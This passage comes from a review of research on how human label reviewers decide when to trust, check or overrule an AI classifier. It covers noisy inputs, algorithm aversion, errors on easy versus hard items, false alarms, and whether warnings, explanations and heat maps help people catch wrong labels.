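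Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, studied how people decided when to follow the AI. In one version of the task, 75 people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. In the other, 60 people saw the AI's answer together with the photograph, as most label reviewers do. People who see the label at once never record an independent answer, so the researchers had to infer how often they switched. The idea is that someone can be right in two ways when the AI is right:

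share right = p + (1 − p) × s

In this method, p is the chance that the person would have been right alone, and s is the chance that they adopt the AI's answer when it differs from theirs. If people name an object correctly 40% of the time alone and 85% of the time when the AI's answer is right, then s is (0.85 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 75%. The researchers estimated p from how hard others had found the photograph and how well the person did without help. An organisation could estimate p by having reviewers label a sample of inputs without seeing the classifier's labels. The method assumes that people who already agree with the AI keep their answer.

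People adopted the AI's answer more often when they were unsure of their own, when the AI was more confident, and when they had a more accurate version of the AI. Nobody told them how accurate it was, so they must have learned this from the feedback. Both this pattern and their accuracy were similar whether they saw the AI's label immediately or answered first. Their accuracy with the three versions was 57%, 62% and 68% when they saw the label immediately, and 56%, 61% and 65% when they answered first.

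People recognised nearly all the pictures that had no noise and were close to guessing at the highest noise level. The AI's help improved their accuracy most at the levels in between, probably because people need little help with clear pictures and the AI can offer little on the noisiest ones. Tejeda and colleagues analysed reliance by confidence, not noise level, so the paper does not directly show that people followed the AI more as the pictures got noisier. One would expect this at moderate noise, where a person may be unsure while a retrained classifier is still confident.

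The researchers also compared people's switching habits with randomly generated rules. The average participant's habits ranked at the 97th, 87th and 92nd percentiles with the three versions. These rankings are good but less impressive than they sound, since many of the random rules make little sense, such as following the AI mainly when it is unsure.

These participants had advantages that most reviewers lack. They were judging everyday objects, so they had a good sense of when to trust their own eyes. They also rated their confidence each time, which may have made them think harder, and they were shown the right answer after every photograph. A clerk who checks scanned letters may never learn which smudged letters the classifier got wrong, and so can't learn whether to trust its labels on those letters over their own reading.

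### Unfamiliar and incomplete inputs

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested how people respond to an AI on inputs unlike its training data. Two of the three tasks used American court records. Participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, or would break the terms of pretrial release, from seven facts such as age and number of earlier arrests. The AI was trained only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, depending on the task. In the third task, participants read a short online biography and chose among five professions. The AI was trained only on biographies of at least 281 characters. Each participant judged ten cases within the AI's training range and ten outside it.

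| Task | Unfamiliar cases | Fall in AI accuracy | Agreement with the AI on unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court records (two tasks) | Younger defendants | About 10 points | Lower |
| Biographies | Shorter texts | About 7 points | Higher |

In the court tasks, people were right to agree less with the AI on younger defendants, and they also accepted fewer of its wrong predictions about them. People with the AI's help tended to do worse than the AI alone on familiar cases, but occasionally did slightly better on cases with younger defendants. In the biography task, people agreed with the AI more on the texts where it was less accurate.

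Input quality may account for the difference. Younger defendants' records are unfamiliar to the AI, but they give the reader the same seven types of facts as older defendants' records. Short biographies are also unfamiliar to the AI, and they give the reader less information than longer ones. With less text, people have fewer grounds to reject the AI's answer, so they may accept it. Liu and colleagues instead suggest that people have stronger intuitions about professions, which could have led participants to overrule the AI more often on the longer texts. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the tasks differ in many other ways and only one used shorter inputs.

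A reviewer can also learn which visible conditions tend to accompany failure. In *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told people monitoring an automated system that its reliability depended on the context. In conditions known to make detection poor, these people detected significantly more of its failures than participants in earlier experiments who had not been told this. Because people were not randomly assigned to the two groups, some other difference may have contributed. The information is useful because a reviewer can see that a picture is noisy without knowing how the machine performs on noisy pictures.

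None of these experiments isolates the effect of seeing that an input is poor. The design of *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) comes fairly close. It showed participants photographs from Steyvers and colleagues' collection, each randomly assigned one of the two highest noise levels. Participants made a first choice and then saw an AI's recommendation. Random assignment separates the effect of noise from that of the object in the photograph. But everyone could see the noise, so the design cannot separate how much the noise warns people from how much it harms their own judgement.

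A direct test would keep the classifier's labels the same and change only what reviewers see. If the classifier had labeled blurred photographs, one group of reviewers could see the blurred copies, a second the sharp originals, and a third the sharp originals with a note that the classifier had received blurred ones. Comparing the second and third groups would show the effect of the note, and comparing the first and third would show mainly the effect of losing visual detail. The same design would work for recorded speech, medical scans or sensor readings. Few such tests appear to exist, so the size of each effect on label reviewers is unknown.

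### When the person and the model see different pictures

Many models shrink a picture before processing it, so the model's input may be better or far worse than a reviewer would judge from the original. If a photograph is 4,032 pixels wide and the model accepts 336, each pixel the model receives stands for a block of 12 by 12 pixels in the original. A blur 6 pixels wide is visible to a person on a large screen but covers only half a pixel in the model's copy, so a reviewer who notices it may overestimate its effect on the model. Printed letters 12 pixels high are easy for a person to read, but they shrink to a height of one pixel, so the model can't read them.

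Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, measured the first of these mismatches in models that answer questions about images. They used pictures that contradict what a model expects, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder. A model that relies on the picture answers "eagle", while one that relies on its expectations answers "parrot". The researchers blurred the pictures or added noise and fitted an equation for the chance that the picture's answer wins:

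log-odds that the picture wins = a × log(clarity) − b × (strength of the expectation) + constant

For blur, clarity is 1 / (1 + σ²), where σ is the width of the blur in pixels. The weight a measures how much the answer depends on clarity. Three of the 11 openly available models receive pictures at a fixed size, 224 or 336 pixels across. For these models, a was close to zero (0.06, 0.07 and −0.01) when the researchers degraded the full-size picture, but rose to 0.31, 0.31 and 0.33 when they applied the same blur and noise after shrinking it. By the equation, a blur of 10 pixels would divide the odds that the answer follows the picture by about 1.3 if a is 0.06, and by about 4.2 if a is 0.31.

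Blur that reaches the model makes it more likely to give the typical answer. For seven models tested at a fixed input size, the strongest blur reduced the share of pictures that overrode the model's expectation by 20 to 48 percentage points, whether that expectation was weak or strong. These errors can be hard to catch for a reviewer who sees the same blurred picture, because the typical answer, such as "parrot" for a shape on a pirate's shoulder, also seems plausible to a person.

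Clarity and expectation together explained only 3% to 10% of the variation in the models' answers, so they are poor predictors of whether any one label is wrong. Vankadaru and DuTell also did not test human reviewers. But the experiment shows that a reviewer who wants to use blur as a warning should look at the copy the model received, which an organisation could display beside the original.

Editing a picture also does not have the same effect as taking a better one. Sharpening the object that contradicted the expectation, or increasing its contrast, did not make the models rely more on undegraded pictures. Cropping these pictures to the object made most of the models rely on them less, by up to 13 percentage points.

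Blur can make a correct label look wrong when the screen also shows a map of the parts of the picture that influenced the model. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim, 2022) gives the example of a blurred photograph of a man with a fish. The model gave the correct label, "fish", but the map highlighted the man, so a reviewer who compares the two might reject the label. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to produce maps from blurred pictures that resemble those from sharp ones, and people performed better with these maps.

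### When the reviewer makes the scan

In ultrasound, the person who reviews the label often also produces the input. In *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules* (Edström, Makouei and colleagues, 2025), 20 operators scanned the same five patients, each with a lump in the thyroid gland. The operators were eight medical students, three junior doctors and nine senior trainees who used ultrasound every week. Each operator assessed the lump, froze the image that showed it best, and marked the area for S-Detect, a commercial program that calls a lump possibly benign or possibly malignant. The operator then saw the program's answer and could revise their assessment. The researchers used each assessment to determine whether the patient needed a biopsy, and compared the result with the judgement of three experts.

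S-Detect was right 71% of the time on average, but its accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. Each patient stayed at one ultrasound machine, so the program's different answers about the same lump must have come from differences in the images rather than in the patient or the equipment. Li and Wang write that the choice of view, the pressure on the probe, the focus and the selected area can all change the input to such a program.

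The range across operators could be due to chance, because each scanned only five patients, so it does not show that some consistently produced better images for the program. The program was right in every scan of two patients, 90% of scans of a third, 55% of a fourth, and only 15% of scans of the one patient with cancer. If every operator had the same chance of a right answer on a given patient, about one of the 20 would be expected to score 40% and one or two to score 100%. The program was also no more accurate for the experienced operators (72%) than for the students (74%), although experts rated the experienced operators' scanning much more highly (4.3 against 2.6 out of 5). The experiment shows that the image affects the program's accuracy, but not that ordinary scanning skill produces images the program can classify correctly.

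On average, the program did not improve the operators' biopsy recommendations, which were right 69.8% of the time before they saw its answer and 69.3% afterwards. They changed 11 of 90 recommendations, four from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. These numbers are too small to show that the program did harm. The researchers did not measure the quality of the frozen images, so it is unclear whether the operators could have seen which ones would cause the program to give a wrong answer.

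An operator who doubts the answer can move the probe and run the program again, but someone reviewing stored images cannot. Whether rescanning helps depends on how much the answer varies. If repeated scans by one operator varied as much as scans by different operators, three scans of the patient on whom the program was right 55% of the time would conflict about 74% of the time, which would alert the operator. Three scans of the patient with cancer would all come back "possibly benign" about 61% of the time, which might reassure the operator.

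## How the errors people see change their later reliance

After a few hundred letters, an employee has an opinion of the classifier, which affects how closely they check the next label. They can base that opinion only on the errors they notice, which may differ a good deal from the errors the classifier makes.

### An error rate built from flags

A reviewer who never learns the right answers can judge the classifier only by how often they flag its labels. If e is the share of labels that are wrong, then

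apparent error rate = e × catch rate + (1 − e) × wrongful flag rate.

The employee who flagged 60 wrong labels and 90 right ones in a thousand would think that the classifier was wrong 15% of the time, when its true error rate was 10%. Errors that are hard to see can make a classifier look better than it is. Suppose a reviewer uses two classifiers and wrongly flags 1% of the right labels from each:

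| Classifier | True error rate | Catch rate | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 5% | 95% | 5.7% |
| Hidden errors | 10% | 30% | 3.9% |

A classifier could make twice as many errors as another and still seem more accurate if its errors fell on harder cases. Real judgements can be distorted in the same direction. Participants in a study by Papenmeier and colleagues estimated the same level of classifier accuracy at 66% when the errors were on easy sentences and 78% when they were on undecidable ones.

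People may also judge a system by how often it agrees with them. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) proposes this to explain how people assess advisers when they get no feedback. With two categories and unrelated mistakes, a reviewer who is right h of the time will agree with a classifier that is right a of the time on a share

agreement = h × a + (1 − h) × (1 − a).

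If a reviewer is right 75% of the time and the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the reviewer's, each extra point of classifier accuracy adds half a point of agreement, so agreement is a reasonable guide to the classifier's accuracy. Agreement can mislead when the classifier and reviewer make the same mistakes. A classifier that is right 80% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would agree with this reviewer on 65% of items, while one that is right only 70% of the time but wrong on every item the reviewer gets wrong would agree on 95%.

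The trust people form by seeing an AI's right and wrong answers carries over to their next decision. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors each diagnosed 30 synthetic patients. For each patient, they gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's and could change their own. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI. When the AI disagreed with them and was wrong, they switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When the AI disagreed and was right, they kept their own diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The study did not assign trust levels at random, so doctors who trusted the AI more may also have differed in skill or confidence.

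These doctors could correct their opinion of the AI after every case. Without feedback on each case, a reviewer who misses errors may come to trust the classifier more, check less and miss more errors still. In Matzen and colleagues' study, participants who overestimated the model caught fewer of its mistakes, but overestimating it could be either a cause or a result of missing them.

### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

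Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs better than a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) argued in *Algorithm Aversion* that people develop it by watching the algorithm make mistakes. In their first experiment, 361 people acted as university admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done, as a percentile of their class. Before the predictions that counted, one group made 15 practice predictions and saw the results. Another saw a statistical model's results, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus.

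In all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. In one of these experiments, the alternative to the model was another participant's predictions, so pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation. The model was the better choice in every experiment. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's when predicting students' success, and almost twice as large when ranking American states by airline passengers. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. Seeing errors in a person's predictions did not significantly reduce how often people chose those predictions.

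Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable, because the researchers had introduced it as sophisticated and its practice predictions then missed by an average of 23 percentiles. But people's own predictions missed by an average of 27, and this hardly changed their confidence in themselves. In the first experiment, people would have earned an average bonus of $1.78 by always choosing the model and $1.38 by always choosing their own predictions.

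The result is less certain among people who had seen the model perform better. Their preference against the model was not statistically significant in the first airline experiment, but it was in a repeat with 1,036 people.

Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants every error, then asked them to make one choice for all later predictions. In contrast, a label reviewer misses some errors and can accept or reject each label separately. A reviewer might therefore lose faith in a good classifier whose errors are obvious but keep relying on a worse one whose errors are hard to notice.

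### What an easy error implies

People can lose trust in a reliable aid after noticing its errors. In experiments reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, students used an automated aid to help them look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it err they distrusted even reliable versions, unless the researchers had explained why it might make mistakes.

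According to the easy-errors hypothesis, people lose more trust in an automated aid when it makes an error on a task that looks easy. In early target-detection experiments, people whose aid failed on easy items also disagreed with it more on difficult ones, and performed worse as a result.

A mistake on an easy item can be good evidence of a wider problem. If a birthday card arrives labelled as an insurance claim, the system may have attached every label to the wrong letter, in which case many plausible labels will be wrong too. A mistake on an easy item can also be stronger evidence of low ability than a mistake on a difficult one. If a strong clerk misfiles 4% of easy letters and 40% of difficult ones, and a weak clerk misfiles 20% and 80%, the weak clerk is five times as likely to misfile an easy letter but only twice as likely to misfile a difficult one. For a clerk who is equally likely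 to be strong or weak, one mistake on an easy letter lowers the chance that they are strong from 50% to 17%, while one on a difficult letter lowers it only to 33%.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people reason about AI in this way, and that it misleads them because tasks that are hard for people may not be hard for an AI. They write the difficulty that a person expects a task to have for an AI as

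expected difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI.

The person judges the AI entirely by human standards when λ is 1 and knows exactly what the AI finds hard when λ is 0.

Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5, a 2023 model. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly and people 67%. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by how many people got it wrong. ChatGPT got about a fifth wrong at every level of difficulty, so a wrong answer to an easy problem was no worse a sign of its ability than a wrong answer to a hard one. But the 911 people who predicted its performance expected it to get around 90% of the easiest problems right and 65% of the hardest.

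About 800 people then predicted ChatGPT's chance of solving one hard problem, saw its result on a different problem, and predicted again. The paper estimates that failing an easy problem lowered their prediction about 5 percentage points more than failing a hard one, and that solving a hard problem raised it about 13 points more than solving an easy one. The effect of failing an easy problem was modest, about half as large as when people judged another person.

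If a classifier's errors are unrelated to how difficult people find the letters, reviewers can use the easy letters to estimate its error rate on the difficult ones. If 5% of the easy letters have wrong labels, about 5% of the difficult ones will too, including letters where no reviewer can see the error. If the classifier struggles with the same letters people do, its error rate will be higher on the difficult letters than on the easy ones. If it struggles most with letters people find easy, as the models Kelly and colleagues tested tended to, its error rate will be lower on the difficult letters.

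### Reliance across different tasks

The assumption that ability is general can also lead people to overuse an AI. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, 117 participants assigned 60 mathematics problems to either a person or an AI and learned whether each answer was right. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best plan was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. By the end, 34% of participants were giving the AI both kinds when it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box". On ten problems of each kind, the best plan would yield about 14.4 right answers, and the AI alone would yield 13.2.

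*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) likewise found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

People sometimes learn where a system fails. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), 56 students steered a simulated ship away from collisions with help from an automated adviser. Its advice to turn was never wrong on easy problems, but it was wrong on 27% of moderate ones and 41% of difficult ones. Students followed the advice 81% of the time on easy problems, 73% on moderate ones and 64% on difficult ones. The researchers had expected people to rely on the adviser most on difficult problems, and suggest that its noticeable errors there discouraged them. Some of the drop came from students rejecting wrong advice, but they also followed correct advice less often on difficult problems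 than on moderate ones.

An error can also seem foolish because of the answer itself, even when the task is no easier. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents or expectant parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. Asked which car seat to buy, a chatbot might explain where to install one or recommend a baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person would more easily make the first mistake. Parents who saw the second, less reasonable kind lost more trust, although other parents had rated both kinds equally useless. Afterwards, 39% of them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable kind. Far fewer then used the chatbot (1.3% and 3.3%, or roughly 6 and 15 people), so the difference in actual use is much less certain.

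### Bidding for a tool after seeing its errors

In a more recent experiment, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured reliance with money and found no clear evidence that errors on easy tasks reduce it more than errors on hard ones. For *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, they recruited 577 American adults to judge a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from a simple chain of three boxes to seven boxes with a fork. They saw it fail one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They earned ten cents each time they correctly predicted whether it would succeed. They then saw a summary of the results, including the error rate.

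Next, participants bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the instructions themselves. They earned $0.50 for each success. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. People who care only about their average winnings should therefore bid $0.50 times their estimated chance of success.

| Failures in ten demonstrations | Mean bid | Chance of success implied by the bid | Success rate shown |
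|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | 54% | 90% |
| 3 | $0.24 | 48% | 70% |
| 5 | $0.21 | 42% | 50% |

More errors led to lower bids, and both decreases were statistically significant. But from the first row to the last, the success rate in the demonstrations fell by 40 percentage points, and the chance of success implied by the bids fell by only 12. Participants may have doubted their own instructions or disliked the risk of losing money, which would lower bids in every row. Even so, they reacted to the extra errors much less than they would have if they had taken the demonstrations at face value.

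The mean bid was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.161). Easy errors also didn't matter more when there were several. The standard error was about a cent, so the experiment can't rule out that easy errors lowered bids by around three cents more than hard ones, the same drop that two extra errors caused.

Anthis and colleagues also tested whether errors on easy diagrams did as much damage as a set of errors on hard diagrams with two more errors in it, allowing a margin of five cents. The comparison of three easy errors with five hard ones passed the test, and the comparison of one with three narrowly failed. Since two extra errors cost only two or three cents, a five-cent margin is too generous for either result to mean much.

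### Why easy errors did not lower the bids

Easy errors usually reduce reliance more than hard ones, and one of the main reasons is that people miss more of the hard ones. Papenmeier and colleagues' participants had to find the errors themselves, and missed many of those on ambiguous sentences. Anthis and colleagues probably removed this reason by giving everyone a summary of how often the tool had failed, in which errors on complex diagrams counted just as much as errors on simple ones. Any remaining effect had to come from what people inferred from the errors.

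Participants also saw the tool attempt all ten diagrams, so those who saw it fail on easy ones saw it succeed on hard ones. In the example of the two clerks, one success and one mistake leave a 37.5% chance that the clerk is strong, whether the mistake was on the easy letter or the difficult one. This follows from a common model of test performance, in which the strong clerk's odds of success are a fixed multiple of the weak clerk's (here six) on every task. Under that model, only the total score on a given set of tasks affects the estimate of ability. Dreyfuss and Raux revealed only one result, so no other result could offset it. People may therefore reason about ability as Dreyfuss and Raux describe and still bid the same amount after errors on easy diagrams as after errors on hard ones.

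The use of bids may also matter. Participants rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity" before and after the task, and easy errors did hurt these ratings more (p = 0.036, on a one-sided test). Those statements concern AI in general, whereas a bid concerns one diagram and the participant's own ability to describe it. Users of a generative tool may also wonder whether a failure came from the tool or from their instructions, but a classifier that labels letters takes no such instructions.

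Anthis and colleagues suggest that people don't mind unusual error patterns if they are easy to learn. Their tool failed on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams, and the demonstrations ran roughly in order of difficulty, so participants could work out where it was weak. They could then bid less for some diagrams and more for others, and the average bid would not show this. The researchers propose testing this explanation with errors that follow a less obvious pattern. They also found that people who rarely read or watch anything about AI bid less after seeing five easy errors than after five hard ones. This result came from an exploratory search through many comparisons, so it needs a new test.

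### How correcting errors affects perceived accuracy

Reviewers who repair a label spend longer on the error than those who only flag it, which may make the error easier to remember. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) tested whether repairing errors makes a system seem less accurate. In the first experiment, 107 people checked 90 images in which a simulated system had drawn boxes around human faces. Some only said whether each result was right. Others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. The researchers told half of each group that the system was learning from their answers, but it was right on 80% of the images in every round.

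The paper's abstract reports that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. In this experiment, however, neither measure showed a statistically significant difference between the two kinds of feedback, though perceived accuracy came close (p = 0.050). People who redrew boxes gave a worse account of how the system had changed over time. Believing that the system was learning made no difference.

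*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), by the same researchers, provides stronger evidence. People who gave feedback rated the system as significantly less accurate (p < 0.01). The new experiment reused part of that study's data, so it does not independently confirm the finding.

The other two experiments used short passages from history and computer science textbooks. A classifier labelled each passage and listed the five words that had influenced it most. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the label and rated the words, and some also chose better words. Neither kind of feedback affected trust or perceived accuracy among 144 online workers or 94 students.

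Participants' opinions of the system also drifted when the system had not changed. In the face experiment, they thought it was less accurate in the third round than in the first. In both text experiments, they thought it had become more accurate. Missed errors are unlikely to explain this, because the researchers excluded anyone who misjudged more than a quarter of either the right or the wrong outputs. Two people can therefore notice the same errors and still form different opinions of the system.

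Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to subjectivity, because people can disagree about which words matter most, while a face is either in the box or not. But the text system also showed its reasons, and participants may have come to accept them. The experiments did not vary subjectivity separately, so they can't show which explanation is right.

People who lose confidence in a system's accuracy do not always use it less. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its output even slightly. A reviewer who can correct labels might therefore rate the classifier lower but still prefer to keep using it.

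### False alerts and missed cases

Research on automated aids has long linked false alarms to people ignoring alerts, and part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose two programs check the same 1,000 scans, of which 50 show a tumour:

| Program | Tumours marked | Tumours missed | Healthy scans marked | Marks that are right | Unmarked scans with a tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks freely | 45 | 5 | 95 | 32% | 0.6% |
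| Marks sparingly | 30 | 20 | 10 | 75% | 2.1% |

A radiologist has good reason to doubt a mark from the first program, since two in three are false. Missed tumours are much weaker evidence of whether a mark is right, but they are a reason to search unmarked scans more carefully, especially the second program's, which contain four times as many tumours as the first's.

Radiologists can learn about a program's false marks more easily than its missed targets, because people catch false marks more easily, as they did in Matzen and colleagues' letter search. People are therefore likely to stop trusting the program's marks before they stop trusting that unmarked areas are clear, even when missed targets are the greater danger.

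Direct evidence for this difference is mixed. Pharmer and colleagues cite false alerts as an example of errors that operators notice and that may reduce their trust. But in the early target-detection experiments, missed targets and false alarms had similar effects on trust and on how often people disagreed with the aid. False alarms should do more damage than misses mainly where people can check an alert quickly and seldom find out what the system missed.

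## Interface cues and procedures meant to expose errors

An aid can help reviewers distinguish wrong labels from correct ones, or it can just make them more willing to flag labels, so the informative tests measure how reviewers treat both correct and wrong labels. By that standard, the most promising aids make a specific error easy to check or show reviewers where the system tends to fail, while general warnings have done worst.

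### General warnings

A general warning contains no information about any particular label, so at most it should change how readily people flag labels. Peters and Scharlau found that a warning barely changed this. They told all participants that the AI was good at classifying the images but could make errors. They also told about half the participants to stay cautious, because some errors would be obvious to a human and intuition was a useful guide to the rest. The AI's advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks, before returning to 90%.

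| Instruction | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 54.0% | 14.1% |
| Sceptical | 55.8% | 14.9% |

If each rejection counts as a flag, d′ is about 1.17 for the neutral group and 1.19 for the sceptical group. The paper concludes that the sceptical instruction worsened performance, since that group improved slightly less over its own unaided results, mainly because it made less use of correct advice. But the difference was very small, and the sceptical group did no worse while the advice was deteriorating. The instruction helped in one of the study's four experiments.

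The neutral group had also heard that the AI could err, so the study compares a strong warning with a mild one. Participants also noticed the decline themselves, and their trust fell after the accuracy of the advice had dropped below 75%. Distrust rose more in the neutral group than in the sceptical one.

Warnings have done little better in other studies. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on whether people notice false answers from chatbots, cites a trial in which the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how often medical students took its diagnostic advice. In another trial it cites, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people advice on logic and estimation problems, with either a permanent disclaimer, highlighting on words where the model's uncertainty was high, or advice that only implied the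 answer. Each aid reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task, but people generally became no better at accepting the AI's advice when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. One would expect this result if the aids made people more suspicious without helping them see errors.

### Explanations and the cost of checking

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people agree with an AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Explanations had looked more promising than warnings because a bad reason might expose a wrong label. The study included tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text. People and the AI were about equally accurate, so each could in principle have corrected the other.

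Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that those explanations did not save people any work. In a reading comprehension task, for example, reading the AI's reasons takes about as much effort as answering the question. They propose that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In a simple version, checking is worthwhile if

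chance that the label is wrong × chance that checking reveals it × harm of accepting it > effort of checking.

An explanation should reduce overreliance only if people would not otherwise check the classifier's label and the explanation makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile. If the task is already easy, people will check without an explanation.

To test this, the researchers asked people which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could find the error. In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted route reduced overreliance on large mazes but made no difference on small or medium ones. Accuracy on the large mazes also rose, so participants were not just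 rejecting more suggestions overall.

The researchers had also predicted a benefit on medium mazes, and suggest that these were not hard enough. That may be true, but the theory is difficult to test if nobody can say in advance how hard a maze must be. A second experiment supports the theory more directly. People accepted more wrong exits when the AI's route appeared as written directions ("left, up, right") than when it was highlighted, and about as many as when they had no explanation.

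In a further experiment, 114 people accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned them $0.50 than when it earned $0.01. The bonus in the emissions experiment had no such effect, but only the most accurate tenth of participants could win it. If the AI is wrong on a fifth of the mazes and checking always reveals the error, checking adds an average of 10 cents per maze to a person's earnings at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower. Explanations may fail when errors are rare because checking then earns people so little. If the AI is wrong on one maze in a hundred, checking adds only half a cent per maze, even at the higher rate.

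In a small exploratory study, the researchers made errors as obvious as they could by turning the route blue where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit. The sample is too small to show that overreliance would disappear in general. Even if 18% of people would accept at least one wrong exit under these conditions, there would be about a 5% chance that nobody in a group of 15 would do so.

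The larger problem is that a program can turn the line blue only if it can detect that the route is impossible, in which case it could reject the answer without a reviewer. The result shows that people will overrule an AI when they can see it is wrong, which is evidence against the idea that they always defer to machines. It does not show that real explanations can make errors this visible. Even the ordinary highlighted routes exposed errors better than many real explanations do, because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw.

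Links to sources are a more practical way to make checking easier. In a large experiment described by Blanchard and colleagues, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations from a language model increased reliance on both its right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

### Explaining a label with similar pictures

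*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) tested explanations on a task that closely resembles label review. People saw a photograph, a classifier's label and its confidence, and said whether the label was right. Half of the labels were wrong. Some people also saw up to five pictures from the predicted category that the classifier had rated as similar to the photograph. Others saw such pictures with boxes linking matching parts, such as the wings in two photographs. Two classifiers produced these boxed explanations, each using a different method.

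These are the results for photographs of birds, with about 60 people in each group. The last column shows how accurate reviewers with the same two rates would be if 85% of the labels were right, which is close to the classifiers' real accuracy.

| Explanation | Catch rate | Wrongful flag rate | d′ | c | Accuracy, half of labels right | Accuracy, 85% of labels right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
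| None | 41% | 10% | 1.05 | 0.75 | 66% | 83% |
| Similar pictures | 33% | 4% | 1.35 | 1.11 | 65% | 87% |
| Matching parts, first method | 53% | 14% | 1.17 | 0.50 | 70% | 81% |
| Matching parts, second method | 50% | 15% | 1.04 | 0.51 | 68% | 80% |

The paper concludes that the matching parts were the most useful explanation because they helped people reject wrong labels. But people who saw them also rejected more correct labels, and their d′ was little or no higher than without an explanation. Most of the gain in accuracy came from people being more willing to flag labels, which helped because half of the labels were wrong. At the classifiers' real accuracy, the same behaviour would make reviewers slightly less accurate than they would be with no explanation.

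People who saw similar pictures without boxes caught fewer errors but wrongly flagged very few labels, and their d′ was the highest of all. In one case, the classifier mistook a bird for another kind of flycatcher. All four people who saw only similar pictures accepted the label, while all three who saw the matching parts rejected it. A company might still prefer the plain pictures if it wants few wrongful flags, but it should not use them if it needs to find rare, harmful errors.

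These comparisons are rough because each group reviewed a different classifier's labels on different photographs. On pictures of everyday objects, people without explanations were the most accurate, at 82%, compared with 76–79% for the other groups. People can usually recognise such objects unaided, so the extra pictures may have given them more to look at without helping much.

### Heat maps

A heat map highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced the classifier. It does not show how the classifier used those parts to choose a label, so the map can look sensible even when the label is wrong.

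Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. Of the 47 that included a comparison without maps, 55% found some benefit, 30% found some harm and 70% found no difference on at least one measure. These percentages overlap because one study could report all three results. The review counts results without weighting them by study size, and only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of performance.

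Heat maps helped more often when people judged the model, for instance by predicting its answer or looking for a bias, than when they judged the picture. They usually helped with tasks about the model only when the model was wrong, and with tasks about the picture only when the model was right. A label reviewer has to judge the picture, so a heat map is more likely to help them confirm a correct label than catch a wrong one. It is more useful to an engineer checking whether a classifier relies on hospital markings instead of bones.

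### Showing how the system reached its advice

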